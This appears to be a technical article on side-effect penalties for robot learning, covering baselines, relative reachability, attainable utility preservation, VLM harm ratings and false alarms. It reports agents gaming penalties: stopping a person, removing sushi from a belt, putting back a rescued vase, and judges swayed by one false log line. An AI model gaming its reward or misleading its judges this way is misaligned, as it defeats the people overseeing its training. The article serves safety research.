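A two-image judge uses the before-image as its baseline. If a person takes the glass to the sink while the robot is carrying the mug, the glass is missing from the after-image and the judge attributes its absence to the robot. A robot that learns from this reward could even get a higher reward by stopping the person.

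Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent's only task was to reach a goal square. When they penalized it for lost possibilities relative to the starting state, it took the sushi off the belt, because once the customer ate the sushi, nobody could restore the starting state.

The alternative is to compare the final scene with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this inaction baseline requires a prediction, and it can lead the agent to undo its own work. In another simulated task, a vase was moving towards the end of a belt, where it would break, and the agent earned a reward for taking it off. With most versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the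 vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent and keeping it intact counted as a deviation.

To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the result of each action with the result of doing nothing for just that step. This stepwise baseline penalizes a change once, when it happens. A robot might nudge the spoon so that it slides off the table two seconds later, so the program also predicts how the scene would develop with and without the nudge. The experiments used a perfect model of the environment to determine the effects of doing nothing.

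Even a perfect prediction can give the wrong answer if doing nothing is a poor baseline for comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

A two-image judge can't use the stepwise baseline, because it is given no images of the steps in between. A laboratory could approximate the inaction baseline by photographing the table before and after periods when the robot is switched off. This would show how often people move the glass, which is part of the 1% in the calculation of p. That is only an average, so a video of the run would be better evidence of who took the glass.

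### Penalizing lost options

Krakovna and colleagues also wanted a penalty that doesn't depend on a list of objects. Their measure, relative reachability, penalizes the robot for making states of the world harder to reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is 1 if the world is already in state y, it shrinks by a discount factor for every step needed to get there, and it is 0 if getting there is impossible. For a current state s and a baseline state b,

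deviation = average over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Suppose the world consists of one glass that can be upright, on its side or broken. Each possible change takes one step, the discount factor is 0.9, and nobody can repair a broken glass. The baseline is an upright glass.

- If the glass is on its side, standing it up takes one step. The only loss is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the average over three states is 0.03.
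- If the glass is broken, the upright and fallen states are out of reach. The losses are 1 and 0.9, and the average is 0.63.

The measure gives a much larger penalty for the worse accident, although nobody has rated either one. It also helps with step 4. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, so a ban on irreversible changes would prevent it from doing its job. With a penalty, the robot can still break the eggs if the omelette is worth more. If an omelette earns a reward of 1 and breaking something carries a penalty of 0.3, the robot gains 0.7 overall. A shortcut through a vase that earns an extra 0.02 isn't worth the same penalty.

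Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with a set of other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a value Q(s, a) for each of these auxiliary goals. It is the total future reward the robot could still earn for that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The new reward is

task reward − λ × (sum of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|) / (sum of Q(s, nothing))

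where "nothing" means taking no action for one step. Suppose the auxiliary goals are to pour water into the glass, to set the table with the spoon and to store something in the cabinet, and that each is worth 10 if the robot does nothing. Breaking the glass lowers the first value to 0 and leaves the others at 10. With the default λ of 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 10/30 = 0.22.

The auxiliary goals don't have to be chosen with side effects in mind. Turner and colleagues generated them at random in small grid worlds, and five goals were enough for the agent to avoid pushing a crate into a corner. A version that planned ahead with a perfect model got the best outcome in all five test environments, but one that learned without such a model failed in the environment with an off-switch.

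Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both need information that two images don't contain. Relative reachability requires the full state of the scene and a model of what the robot could do from there, including whether it can pick up a spoon from the floor. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues computed reachability between all pairs of states, which they say isn't practical beyond grid worlds. A scene with 20 objects that can each be in three states has about 3.5 billion possible states. Attainable utility preservation avoids that calculation, but it needs a learned value function for every auxiliary goal and, at every step, a comparison between the robot's action and doing nothing.

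*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends Turner and colleagues' method to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ during use, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. A vision-language model could in principle supply the scores. But if the adjustment relies on reports of bad outcomes, λ won't rise in response to damage that nobody reports, such as a broken latch.

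### Rating the harm

For step 5, a model could rate the harm directly. In *Damage Risk Quantification for Robot Collisions Using Vision-Language Models*, Kiemel, Öztop and Asfour (2026) tested four models on 100 computer-generated images of something moving towards a robot. The images cover eight categories, from soft objects and mushrooms to animals, water and sharp tools. Each model had to assume a collision and rate the risk of damage to the robot and to the object separately, from 0 to 10.

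The order of the ratings was plausible. All four models rated the risk of damage lowest for soft objects and high for animals, plants and mushrooms. But the ratings for bulky and sharp objects differed between models. Only GLM-4.6V rated bulky objects, such as wrenches and stones, as being at low risk. The ratings also differed on how much water and dust would harm the robot.

If a laboratory divided such a rating by 10 and used it as h, switching models could change the penalty severalfold. If one model rated a stone 2 and another rated it 7, the robot's penalty for the same bump would be 0.2 or 0.7, depending on the model. Kiemel and colleagues had no measurements of real damage, so their results can't show which model was more accurate. They also suggest using speed as a multiplier when it is known, but the images don't show it.

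The models in their test had to predict damage before a collision, while the judge in step 5 has an after-image and can often see the result, such as the pieces of a broken glass. But neither image shows how much people would mind the damage. Only the owner can say whether a chipped mug is worthless or a family heirloom.

### Looking for damage that no image shows

A judge can settle the question about the latch with other sources, but not with images. Guan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot forces a cabinet door open and may damage the hinge without any immediate sign. They suggest sending each suspected event to whichever tool can check it best. Depth maps could help with collisions and distances, while sound and the robot's own sensors could provide information about contact.

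A force sensor in the wrist can register the jolt when the gripper catches the cabinet, and a microphone might pick up a crack. Neither signal proves that the latch is broken, since a solid latch can withstand a hard knock. A refrigerator may have a built-in switch that shows whether its door is closed, and a power meter can show that a lamp no longer draws current. These readings can also mislead, because a switch on the cabinet would show that the door was closed even if the latch no longer held it.

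*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways to verify robot behaviour, points out that rule-based checks in general are repeatable and take few resources to run, but are only as reliable as the estimates and assumptions behind them.

The most direct evidence comes from a functional test, which means trying to use the object. To test the latch, the robot pulls the door with a force that a working latch can resist and checks whether the door opens. It should do the same test before the run, because otherwise a latch that was already broken would count against the robot. The pull must also be gentle enough not to damage the latch.

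A laboratory can test a random sample of runs and scale up the penalty, since testing everything after every run would be slow. If it tests the latch in one run out of ten and subtracts 5 whenever it finds new damage, the expected penalty for breaking the latch is 0.5, the value of h in the example. Unlike the average penalty discussed earlier, this one falls only on runs that broke the latch, so it favours careful behaviour. It works only if the robot can't tell which runs will end with a test, and the rare, large penalties make learning noisier. The laboratory could sample more efficiently by using force readings and always testing the latch after a jolt near the cabinet.

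Having a program use the readings directly is safer than passing them to the image judge as text. In *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026), one false log line indicating success was enough to reverse a model's correct verdict on the images.

### One reward or two checks

Designers can include side effects in the judge's score, or have the judge score only the task and run a separate safety check. The case for a single score is that a learning algorithm ultimately needs one number and that trade-offs are unavoidable. Krakovna and colleagues' omelette example shows why a fixed rule against damage can be too rigid. A combined score also requires the designer to specify how many toppled glasses would cancel out the value of shelving a mug.

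One reason to check task success and side effects separately is that a single score is ambiguous. A score of 0.6 could mean that the robot got the mug most of the way to the shelf, or that it finished the job but knocked over the glass. Wan and colleagues list task success and safety as separate claims that a score can support, and argue that a single success-or-failure label isn't enough. The two checks may also need different inputs. In Navasardyan and colleagues' experiments, cropping the image to the shelf improved verdicts on the task, but a safety check needs an image that includes the rest of the table.

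A separate check can also run during the task. Wan and colleagues note that one wrong action can damage hardware, so verification often has to happen before a task is over. A separate monitor could stop the arm before it knocks over a glass, whereas a two-image judge produces a result only after the glass has fallen.

Laboratories have little reason to combine the results for evaluation, because they can publish a success rate and a damage rate side by side. The results do have to be combined somewhere for training, since a policy learns nothing from a safety check that doesn't affect its reward or its actions. The simplest way is the subtraction in step 6, but it lets a good result on one part make up for a bad result on another. Li, Lin and colleagues ran into this problem with scores for the task, physical plausibility and image quality. In one of their examples, a robot never picked up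 the cube it was supposed to move, but the video was clear and plausible enough to score 0.28.

Their solution was a gate, a rule that sets the reward to zero when the evidence shows a failure, whatever the other scores are. With Doubao 2.1 Pro, the gate reduced wrongly positive rewards from 48 out of 60 to 0. A similar gate for damage would give zero to a successful run that toppled the glass. If a penalty of 0.4 for the glass were subtracted instead, and nothing else was damaged, the same run would receive 0.6, still far more than a harmless failure.

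But a gate makes every false alarm more harmful. The mistaken report about the plate lowers a careful run's reward by 0.05 with subtraction, while a gate removes the entire reward. Luo and colleagues' 1 mm rule was a gate of this kind, and it cut the robot's successes by more than two thirds.

A third option is to keep the two scores separate and set a limit, such as damage in at most 2% of runs. The program then raises λ while the robot exceeds the limit and lowers it while the robot stays below. This avoids choosing λ in advance, and a false alarm does less harm than it does with a gate. However, the limit applies to reported damage, which includes false alarms. If false alarms alone occur in 3% of runs, even a robot that never causes damage will exceed the limit, and λ will keep rising.

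### What false alarms cost

A false alarm lowers the reward for a good run. Lee and colleagues describe a case where Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a robot only 2 out of 5 for successfully opening a drawer. They warn that scoring successes too low weakens the signal a robot learns from.

False alarms can do more harm when they depend on the robot's behaviour. If a flickering lamp sets off the same number of alarms whatever the robot does, subtracting them lowers the score of every kind of run by the same average amount, so learning becomes noisier but the ranking stays the same. If the judge tends to misread the table when the arm is in the way, the robot may learn to park its arm elsewhere, which is harmless. But if the judge reports damage whenever the robot touches something, the robot may learn not to touch things.

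Suppose a robot gets the mug onto a crowded shelf in 60% of attempts if it pushes a bowl aside, and in 20% if it avoids the bowl. The push is needed for the task, so it should carry no penalty. If success earns a reward of 1 and the check wrongly subtracts 0.5 for the push, the average reward is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 for pushing and 0.2 for avoiding the bowl. Training then favours avoiding the bowl, even though that fails in 80% of attempts. If the mistaken penalty is more than 0.6, pushing has a negative average reward, so even standing still scores better.

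Turner and colleagues found an extreme version of this, even though their penalty worked as designed. In their grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could no longer pursue any of its auxiliary goals. The agent therefore earned 1 − λ for reaching the goal, and it never finished its task when λ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalizing every change in what the robot can achieve, including improvements, can discourage desirable changes more than penalizing only losses does.

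Before training, a laboratory can check for this problem by having a person carry out the task carefully by remote control, including runs in which the arm has to push something aside, and counting the penalties. Every penalty for a necessary push is a mistake in step 4. Penalties for objects that never moved are mistakes in step 2, and better images or a narrower question might remove them.
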